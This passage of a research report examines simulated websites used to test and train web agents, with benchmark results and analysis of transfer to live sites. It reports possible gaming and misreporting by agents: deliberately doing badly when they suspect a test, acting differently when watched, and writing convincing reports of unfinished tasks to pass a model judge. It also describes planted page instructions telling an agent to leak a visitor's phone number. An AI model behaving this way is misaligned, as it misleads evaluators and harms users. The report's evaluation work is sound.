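**Outdated and contradictory sources.** On the flat-letting site, a tester could add an old advertisement that gives Mill 9's rent as 950 while its current page says 1050. The query would read the current record, and the dates on the pages would show the agent which figure is newer. Koc (2026) announced ShellBench in November in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*. It includes problems of this kind, but uses simulated workspaces rather than websites. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in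 Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these workspaces contain emails, receipts, outdated records and sometimes planted malicious instructions. The best of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of the tasks. This total does not show how much the outdated records mattered, but it does show that a simulated test can be hard for a recent model.

The experiments on advertising mostly use pop-ups, which interrupt the agent but do not affect the answer. Sponsored listings could lead the agent to a wrong answer. If Mill 9 appeared above the search results as a paid advertisement, an agent looking for flats that allow pets might choose it without noticing that it doesn't match the filter. A tester could add the advertisement without changing the answer key, and an answer of "Reed" would then suggest that the agent had chosen the advertised flat.

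A page may contain instructions aimed at the agent, such as a line in a flat's description telling it to send the visitor's phone number to a stranger. Simulated sites are a good place to test whether agents obey such instructions, because the test can't harm a real person and a log of requests shows what the agent did. According to Faisal, 15.7% of all attempts in ShellBench failed at least one safety check. Those checks cover more than planted instructions, so the figure does not measure how often agents obeyed them.

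Some questions people ask have no answer stored in the database, such as whether a flat's street is quiet at night or whether the flat would suit someone who works from home. A tester can add reviews that bear on these questions, but has to grade the replies with a rubric or human judgment instead of a query. A simulated test that leaves these questions out covers only part of what people ask, and its score may not apply to the rest. Yuan and colleagues also list things that their self-contained sites cannot reproduce faithfully, including prices that change by the second and documents that several people edit at once.

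Most simulated sites are also much smaller than real ones. Yuan and colleagues say that theirs have tens to hundreds of products, while a real shop may have millions. Size matters most for questions that ask for a superlative or a count. When Miyai and colleagues asked GPT-5 which project on a simulated software platform had the most open issues, it answered after going through only some of the pages. It made the same mistake when looking for the highest-rated product in a price range. It could not have made this mistake on a site that lists all of its 15 products on one page. A generator can easily create more records, and WebShop had over a million products, so the small size of most sites is a choice rather than a limit of the method.

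### Models that suspect a test

Simulated sites could also mislead testers if an agent recognises the test and behaves differently. In alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does something harmful or dishonest when it has the chance, models sometimes write that they may be in a test. Looking for the cheapest flat in North is a very different task, so those remarks don't show how often an agent would suspect that a simulated website is a test.

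But many simulated sites contain obvious clues that they aren't real. The top release in VeriEnv's copy of Discogs has a nonsensical title, and MyPCBench's user is a sitcom character. An agent may also notice that a famous shop has a strange web address or only a dozen products.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested probably matters less for an information question than in an alignment test. The agent still has to find Dock 7 and read the name of its letting agent, because knowing that the site is fake doesn't reveal the answer. The score should therefore still show whether the agent can find the answer. It may not show how hard the agent would normally try, since an agent that suspects a test might search more carefully than it would for a real user, or deliberately do badly.

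Suspicion that a site is simulated could affect the agent's other actions more than its answers. The agent might avoid sending Foss an unrequested enquiry because it expects the tester to check. It might also be less careful than usual, and place an order without confirming the price because it assumes no money will change hands. A database with no unwanted changes after a simulated run is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than a correct answer is of ability.

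ClawBench may contain an example of the difference. In seven of the 26 failures that Zhang and colleagues read, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly finished the task but never submitted the order or form. They call this pattern hesitation and also found it in other models. If the agents stopped because they were wary of spending real money, they might hesitate less in a shop they believed to be fake. But in the paper's main example, a skincare purchase, the run ended while the agent was halfway through typing a street address, which looks more like an interruption than a decision to stop. Running the same purchase on a simulated copy of the shop would help distinguish the two explanations.

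A tester can search an agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a lack of them proves little, because written reasoning can be incomplete. A more direct method is to build two versions of a site, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic names, addresses and records, and compare the agent's behaviour on each. If it sends fewer unrequested messages on the obvious version, the signs have probably changed its behaviour. If it behaves the same on both, the signs may not affect it, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

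## Does practice on simulated websites improve agents on the real web?

Developers use simulated websites to train web agents as well as to test them. They hope that an agent that has learned to find the cheapest flat on simulated letting sites will also do better on real ones. To find out, researchers test an agent on live websites before and after it practises on simulated ones.

### How a verdict becomes a lesson

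The simplest method is to train a model on its own successful runs. In VeriEnv, Chae and colleagues let a small model attempt tasks on 97 simulated sites, discarded every run that the checker rejected, and trained the model to imitate the rest. This method gets no training data from tasks that the model never solves.

Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the agent attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the others:

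advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an agent tries the Dock 7 question four times and replies "Foss", "Vale", "Reed" and "Vale". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The first attempt has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the first attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely.

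The agent has no difference to learn from when all four attempts at a task succeed or all four fail, which happens often with hard tasks. For InfiniteWeb, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built to operate screens, attempt 4,000 generated tasks four times each. With pass-or-fail scoring, the four scores differed on only 174 tasks. Partial credit for completed steps, such as submitting a search or putting an item in the cart, raised this to 767. To give partial credit on an information question, a developer would have to log similar steps, such as choosing the right filter.

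WebFactory instead trains its agent on recordings. Fan and colleagues have a stronger agent complete tasks on the simulated sites and record every step. The agent in training then sees a recorded screenshot and proposes the next action. It earns 0.2 for writing the action in a valid form and up to 0.8 for matching the recorded one. A click, for example, has to land on the right button. AutoWebWorld's agents also practise on recorded steps. This avoids having to run a website during training, but the agent never has to recover from its own mistakes.

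A higher score on the practice sites doesn't show that the agent has learned anything that helps on other sites. On the flat-letting site, it might learn to sort by rent before answering, which would help on most letting sites, or it might learn that the sort button is always just below the search box, which might not help anywhere else. Either lesson would raise its score, even on new questions about the same site, so the test has to use sites the agent hasn't practised on.

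Transfer from training is therefore a separate test of realism from the score comparison in the previous section. A simulation can rank agents correctly but have too little variety for them to learn much from it. Conversely, an agent may learn to use filters on a site full of nonsensical product names, even if its success rate there poorly predicts its success rate on real sites.

### Gains after practice on simulated websites

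Four of the systems described earlier have results for agents that click through websites. The table gives success rates before and after training.

| System | Base model | Practice | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B | Successful runs from 97 sites | WebArena-Lite (simulated) | 7.88% | 13.94% |
| | | | Online-Mind2Web (live) | 13.18% | 20.45% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | The same method | WebArena-Lite (simulated) | 3.03% | 12.73% |
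| | | | Online-Mind2Web (live) | 11.36% | 24.55% |
| InfiniteWeb | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 600 tasks | Online-Mind2Web (live) | 23.0% | 28.7% |
| WebFactory | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Recorded steps from 10 sites | Amazon, Airbnb and Booking (live) | 20.4% | 53.4% |
| AutoWebWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 16,000 steps from 29 sites | WebVoyager (live) | 5.62% | 27.42% |

Every score rose, but the gains are not comparable because the tasks, models and graders differ. All the base models are small, and current agents score far higher on the same live benchmarks.

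VeriEnv's result on WebArena-Lite measures transfer from one set of simulated sites to another. Qwen3-4B went from 13 successes to 23 on the benchmark's 165 tasks, a difference that could be chance. The results on live websites are stronger evidence. On the 220 tasks that Chae and colleagues used from Online-Mind2Web, Llama went from 25 successes to 54, which is very unlikely to be chance. Qwen went from 29 to 45, which is borderline statistically significant. Most of Qwen's improvement was on medium-difficulty tasks, where its success rate rose from 9% to 24%. On hard tasks, its success rate fell from 12% to 7%.

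Chae and colleagues also trained both models on the Agent Data Protocol, a collection of existing training data for agents. Llama then scored 24.09% on Online-Mind2Web, almost as high as with VeriEnv, but Qwen dropped to 11.36%. Chae and colleagues think Llama benefited because the collection overlaps with the test. VeriEnv helped both models, and adding more simulated sites generally raised their scores further.

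InfiniteWeb's gain of 5.7 points on Online-Mind2Web is about 17 tasks out of 300, so chance could explain some of it. The same training raised the model's score on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 24.5% to 31.4%, and repeated runs varied by about one point. The OSWorld score was 27.3% with 200 practice tasks and 29.7% with 400. On MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks, the score rose from 6.4% to 10.3%.

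The desktop result is useful evidence because the agent can't have learned the layout of desktop programs from invented shops and booking sites. Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked at desktop tasks that the original model failed every time and the trained one completed every time, to find out what the agent had learned. One task was to switch a code editor to Arabic. The original model scrolled through the list of languages, concluded that Arabic was not there and stopped after five steps. The trained model tried typing the name, scrolling and clearing the search box until it found the language. In another task, the original model searched for Spotify in the software centre but stopped without installing it, while the trained model installed it.

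These examples suggest that the agent learned to keep trying and to finish what it started, but they were chosen for clarity and don't show how much of the gain came from these habits. Success on tasks in the Chrome browser rose from 22.9% to 36.9%, but it rose by only about one point on spreadsheets and hardly at all on presentations.

WebFactory's gain of 33 points is the largest in the table, and its live test sites were chosen to match the practice sites. The simulated shop corresponds to Amazon, the short-term rental site to Airbnb and the hotel site to Booking. Fan and colleagues wrote 30 tasks for each live site, such as finding a gaming monitor under $300 and adding it to the cart. The 95% confidence intervals, 13% to 30% before training and 43% to 64% after, do not overlap. This is good evidence that practice on an imitation can help with the site it imitates, but weaker evidence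 that it helps on unfamiliar kinds of site.

A comparison with GUI-R1-3B, which learned from a similar amount of human-labelled data, supports the same conclusion. WebFactory's agent beat it 53.4% to 37.0% on the three live sites, but their success rates were almost equal on GUI-Odyssey, a public set of phone tasks, at 40.9% and 41.3%. WebFactory's agent also led 84.2% to 76.3% on GUI-Act-Web, a public set of web tasks, so close matching probably isn't the whole explanation.

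*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* also found the largest gains on new tasks that resembled the practice tasks, in this case on WebShop and MiniWoB++. Both are simulated, so this result doesn't show whether the gains transfer to the live web.

For AutoWebWorld, much of the improvement came from very little practice. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on different numbers of examples:

| Training examples | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
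|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.92% | 1.22% |
| 256 | 17.59% | 7.32% |
| 1,024 | 19.09% | 7.93% |
| 16,253 | 27.42% | 14.02% |

Training on the first 256 examples, each a single step, raised the WebVoyager score from 5.62% to 17.59%. Another 16,000 examples added only about ten points. A few hundred steps can't teach a model much about the variety of the web, so the early gain may come mostly from learning to give actions in the format the test requires. Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 75.9% of WebForge's tasks, scored only 5.46% on this test. The set-up allows 15 actions and shows only the current screenshot, which probably held back models that had not trained for it. The later gains are more likely to come from better browsing.

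### Fictional worlds for search agents

Other projects train agents to send queries and read text without clicking through page layouts. This is a narrower skill, but finding facts on the real web depends on it.

The fictional worlds in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, each built around its own database, are the closest of these to a simulated website with computed answers. The Qwen team tested the trained agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require an agent to collect facts from the real web into a table. For a model with 35 billion parameters, item F1, which scores individual cells, rose from 34.0 to 50.3, and the score for complete rows rose from 13.7 to 24.2. A model with 397 billion parameters improved only from 70.1 to 74.0 on item F1, so the practice may help less when agents are already good at searching.

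Much of the smaller model's gain may have come from learning what search engines and other tools tend to return, rather than from practising searches. In a separate experiment, the Qwen team trained the same starting model only to predict how an environment would respond to an action. The model made no searches during this training, yet its item F1 rose from 33.4 to 46.2.

The benefit of simulated practice also depended on the quality of the simulator. When the Qwen team had an agent practice on office-style tasks simulated by a general-purpose model, its score rose from 65.4 to 66.7 on one benchmark and stayed at about 48 on another. With a model trained for simulation, the scores rose to 69.7 and 55.0. For agents that call software tools, practice lowered the score on one benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5 when the simulator had no detailed instructions, and raised it to 36.1 when it did.

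*SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of about 3,600 fictional documents instead of a model that writes pages on request. A program creates invented people, cities and organisations with links between them, and a language model writes a page about each. Each of the more than 41,000 questions is built from a chain of these links. Before using a link, the system runs 15 searches for the linked page and drops the link if fewer than five find it. This prevents the agent from losing a reward because the search engine could not find the evidence.

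SearchGym compared its agent, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, with ASearcher, an agent of the same size trained with live web search. Both agents used live search to answer difficult questions, with four attempts at each. SearchGym's agent found the answer to 42.7% of the questions in GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, compared with 38.8% for ASearcher. On xbench-DeepSearch, SearchGym's agent scored 49% and ASearcher scored 32%.

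The four-point lead on GAIA amounts to four questions out of 103. The lead on xbench is larger, but Zhang, He and colleagues reported the best of several saved versions of their agent, which tends to raise a score. They also report an average advantage of 10.6% across nine tests, but seven of those tests used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so those seven are not evidence about the live web.

The order of the practice questions also mattered. SearchGym's agent began with simple questions and moved on to harder ones. When the researchers mixed all the questions from the start, the agent's GAIA score fell to 34.0%, below the score of the agent trained on the live web. The comparison with ASearcher is therefore between two whole training methods, and can't show whether the fictional documents themselves were better or worse than live search.

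### Training on live sites, or on both

Some of the best recent results come from training on live websites. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Allen Institute for AI, December 2026) describes web agents that first learned from about 34,000 recorded runs and then practised on live sites, where a model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. This practice raised the score of the largest agent, which has 27 billion parameters, from 64.8% to 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web. On Odysseys, a set of longer tasks, the share it completed perfectly rose from 37.8% to 46.0%.

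So a developer can improve an agent without simulated sites or exact answer keys. The 10.5-point gain on Online-Mind2Web is larger than InfiniteWeb's 5.7, but the agents differ too much in size and earlier training to conclude that live practice is better.

Live websites load slowly, and some attempts take much longer than others, so Ai2 trained on completed attempts while other browsers were still running. This made each training step about three times faster. *Weblica* (2026) reports that timeouts and bot detection made training unstable in WebGym, an earlier system that used live sites.

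Some tasks are also unsuitable for practice on live sites. An agent can search for internships on a real site, but it shouldn't submit hundreds of applications to learn how the form works. Microsoft therefore trains its Fara1.5 agents on both real and simulated sites. *Fara1.5*, by Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, describes six simulated applications, including an email client, a calendar and a marketplace, for tasks that need a login or can't be undone. Of about two million training examples, 12.8% come from these applications, 60% are runs on the web, and the rest cover form filling, reading screenshots and other skills.

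The Fara1.5 agents learn by imitating GPT-5.4. The system keeps a demonstration only if it passes checks for correctness, efficiency and proper handling of points where the agent should ask the user (*Fara-1.5*, 2026). For simulated tasks, a model judge either compares the agent's reply with a stored answer or compares copies of the database from before and after the run.

The nine-billion-parameter Fara1.5 agent succeeded 71.8% of the time on new tasks in the six applications, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, which had trained only on the open web. This suggests that practice on public sites did not prepare an agent well for email and calendars. The new agent also had a newer base model, and it had practised on the same six applications, so the result does not show how well it would handle a real inbox.

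A second experiment does measure transfer to live sites. Awadallah and colleagues built simulated copies of four sites from WebVoyager, trained a nine-billion-parameter model on demonstrations from the copies, and tested it on the originals. The control was the same base model trained on a small amount of data from other sites.

| Live site | Control | With practice on copies | Full Fara1.5 agent |
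|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| All four | 73.4% | 83.4% | 89.8% |

The score rose on all four sites, and the base model was newer and stronger than those in the earlier experiments. But the control had less training overall, in addition to having no practice on these sites, so some of the ten-point gain could come from more examples of any kind. A second control trained on the same number of demonstrations from unrelated sites would separate the two effects.

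Simulated sites are still used to train the newest agents. *WebHarbor* (November 2026) presented 153 simulated sites with databases and 3,518 tasks, many of which require a login or change the site's data. An agent with four billion parameters that practised on these sites became competitive with leading open-source agents on live benchmarks.

### How live are the live tests?

Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager use real websites, but most of these experiments leave out or reduce some of the live web's difficulties. Chae and colleagues removed 80 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks because the sites blocked agents. Wu and colleagues used only the nine most stable WebVoyager sites. Fan and colleagues checked by hand, within 24 hours before the test, that each live task was possible. Awadallah and colleagues used a commercial browser service that reduces blocking.

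These are sensible ways to measure browsing skill. They measure c from the previous section, the share of tasks that an agent completes when the site lets it in. If sites block an agent on 20% of tasks, a ten-point gain in c raises the full live score by only eight points. Practice on simulated sites is unlikely to reduce the blocking, because most of them have no bot detection. WebFactory's sites, for example, turn it off and start with the user already logged in.

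Model judges graded several of the live tests. If their error rates stay constant, the errors shrink the measured gain, just as checker errors shrink the gap between two agents. But if the agent learns to write convincing reports of tasks it has not completed, the judge may pass more failed runs after training, which would inflate the gain. This is a greater concern when the training reward also comes from a model judge, as in MolmoWeb 2, because practice then directly rewards whatever the judge accepts. An agent that practises against an exact answer key is not rewarded for convincing reports, although it can still learn to exploit a faulty checker.

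### Equal amounts of live and simulated practice

A before-and-after comparison shows that simulated practice is better than no further practice. To find out whether it is as good as live practice, researchers have to train the same model both ways, as three studies of search agents have done.

*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which trains agents to search with both text and images, has the simplest comparison. It trained two models with identical settings for one pass through the data. One searched a local copy of Wikipedia, and the other searched Google through a paid service. The model trained with Google scored 1.88 points higher on average across five benchmarks, but local training was 13 times faster.

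The Qwen team compared training in its fictional worlds with training on a live search engine, starting from the same model. Over the first 60 training steps, item F1 on WideSearch reached 50.3 with the fictional worlds and 45.6 with live search. The two agents trained on different questions, because questions about a fictional world have no answers on the real web. The higher score may therefore come from better questions rather than better search results.

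In the third and most recent comparison, *DR Tulu 2* (December 2026), Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters to research questions in general knowledge, finance and science. Its accuracy with live search was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training with live search, and 38.2% after training in simulation. They conclude that there is no gap between simulated and real search, but note that earlier work found one.

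| Study | Simulated practice | Score after simulated practice | Score after live practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProMMSearchAgent* | Copy of Wikipedia | 1.88 points lower | 1.88 points higher |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Fictional worlds | 50.3 | 45.6 |
| DR Tulu 2 | Stored copies of real web pages | 38.2% | 35.4% |

DR Tulu 2 uses "simulation" differently from most of this report, to mean a local search engine over real web pages. To build its collection of pages, the system starts from a set of documents, writes questions about them, predicts the searches an agent is likely to make, and downloads the relevant web pages once. The agent then practises on real writing, with its usual mistakes, repetition and irrelevant detail. The result shows that a developer can replace a live search engine with a stored collection, but not that invented pages would work as well.

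Training on the expanded collection of pages gave better results than training on a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, even with the same questions. This may explain why Chen and colleagues found no gap where others had.

Simulated searches are also cheaper and faster than live ones. Search fees for DR Tulu 2 came to $17.52 in simulated training and $4,548 in live training, and the average time an agent spent waiting for searches in each attempt fell from 186 seconds live to 0.8 seconds simulated. Even if simulated practice were slightly less useful per hour, a developer with a fixed budget could afford far more of it.

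For agents that click through websites, the nearest equivalent is an experiment by Chae and colleagues, who copied sites from WebArena, trained agents only on the copies, and tested them on the originals. These agents improved more than agents trained with PAE, an earlier method in which agents practise on the original sites and a model judges their work. But the two methods also used different tasks and graders, so the result can't show whether the copies were as good for practice as the originals. The originals are also simulated, so the experiment didn't test the agents on the real web.

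A cleaner experiment would train the same model separately on a live site and on a close copy of it, with the same tasks and the same kind of checker. WebFactory, Fara1.5 and MolmoWeb 2 each cover part of this experiment, but none compares live and simulated practice on the same tasks.

### Habits that the simulator rewards

An agent learns what works in its practice environment, including tactics that work only because of that environment's design. The clearest example is the Qwen team's comparison of training in fictional worlds with training on live search. Before training, the agent made about five searches and opened 2.5 pages per task. Both kinds of training reduced searches to about 3.5, but pages opened rose to 4.0 with the fictional worlds and fell to 1.5 with live search.

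The difference arises because the simulator's search snippets are deliberately incomplete, so only the agent trained with live search could learn to skip opening pages. The Qwen team presents this as a success because it shows that a developer can deliberately train a behaviour. It is also evidence that the simulated search engine differs from a real one in a way that changes what agents do.

Whether the habit is useful depends on the task. WideSearch requires large, complete tables, so reading full pages probably helps, and the agent that opened more pages scored higher. If someone just wants to know when an office closes, the same habit could lead the agent to visit several pages unnecessarily.

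Other results suggest that a less helpful search engine can improve training. Chen and colleagues found that training with a weaker one made their agent search more persistently and raised its accuracy on the live web. SearchGym's agent, which had to open a document to read it in full, opened 0.90 pages per question in the live tests, compared with 0.07 for ASearcher, and made fewer searches. When the researchers instead returned full documents with every search, the agent's GAIA score fell from 42.7% to 35.9%. An environment can therefore be less realistic in one respect and still be better for training.

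The persistence that InfiniteWeb's agent learned could be a disadvantage on real sites. Its practice tasks are all meant to be solvable, so an agent that gives up almost never gets full credit. On a real site, the product may be out of stock or the flat already let, and the agent should then stop and say so. A developer could teach this by including some unanswerable questions in the practice tasks. The developer could also put the answer in the search snippet in some fictional worlds but not others, so that the agent has a reason to open a page only when it needs to.
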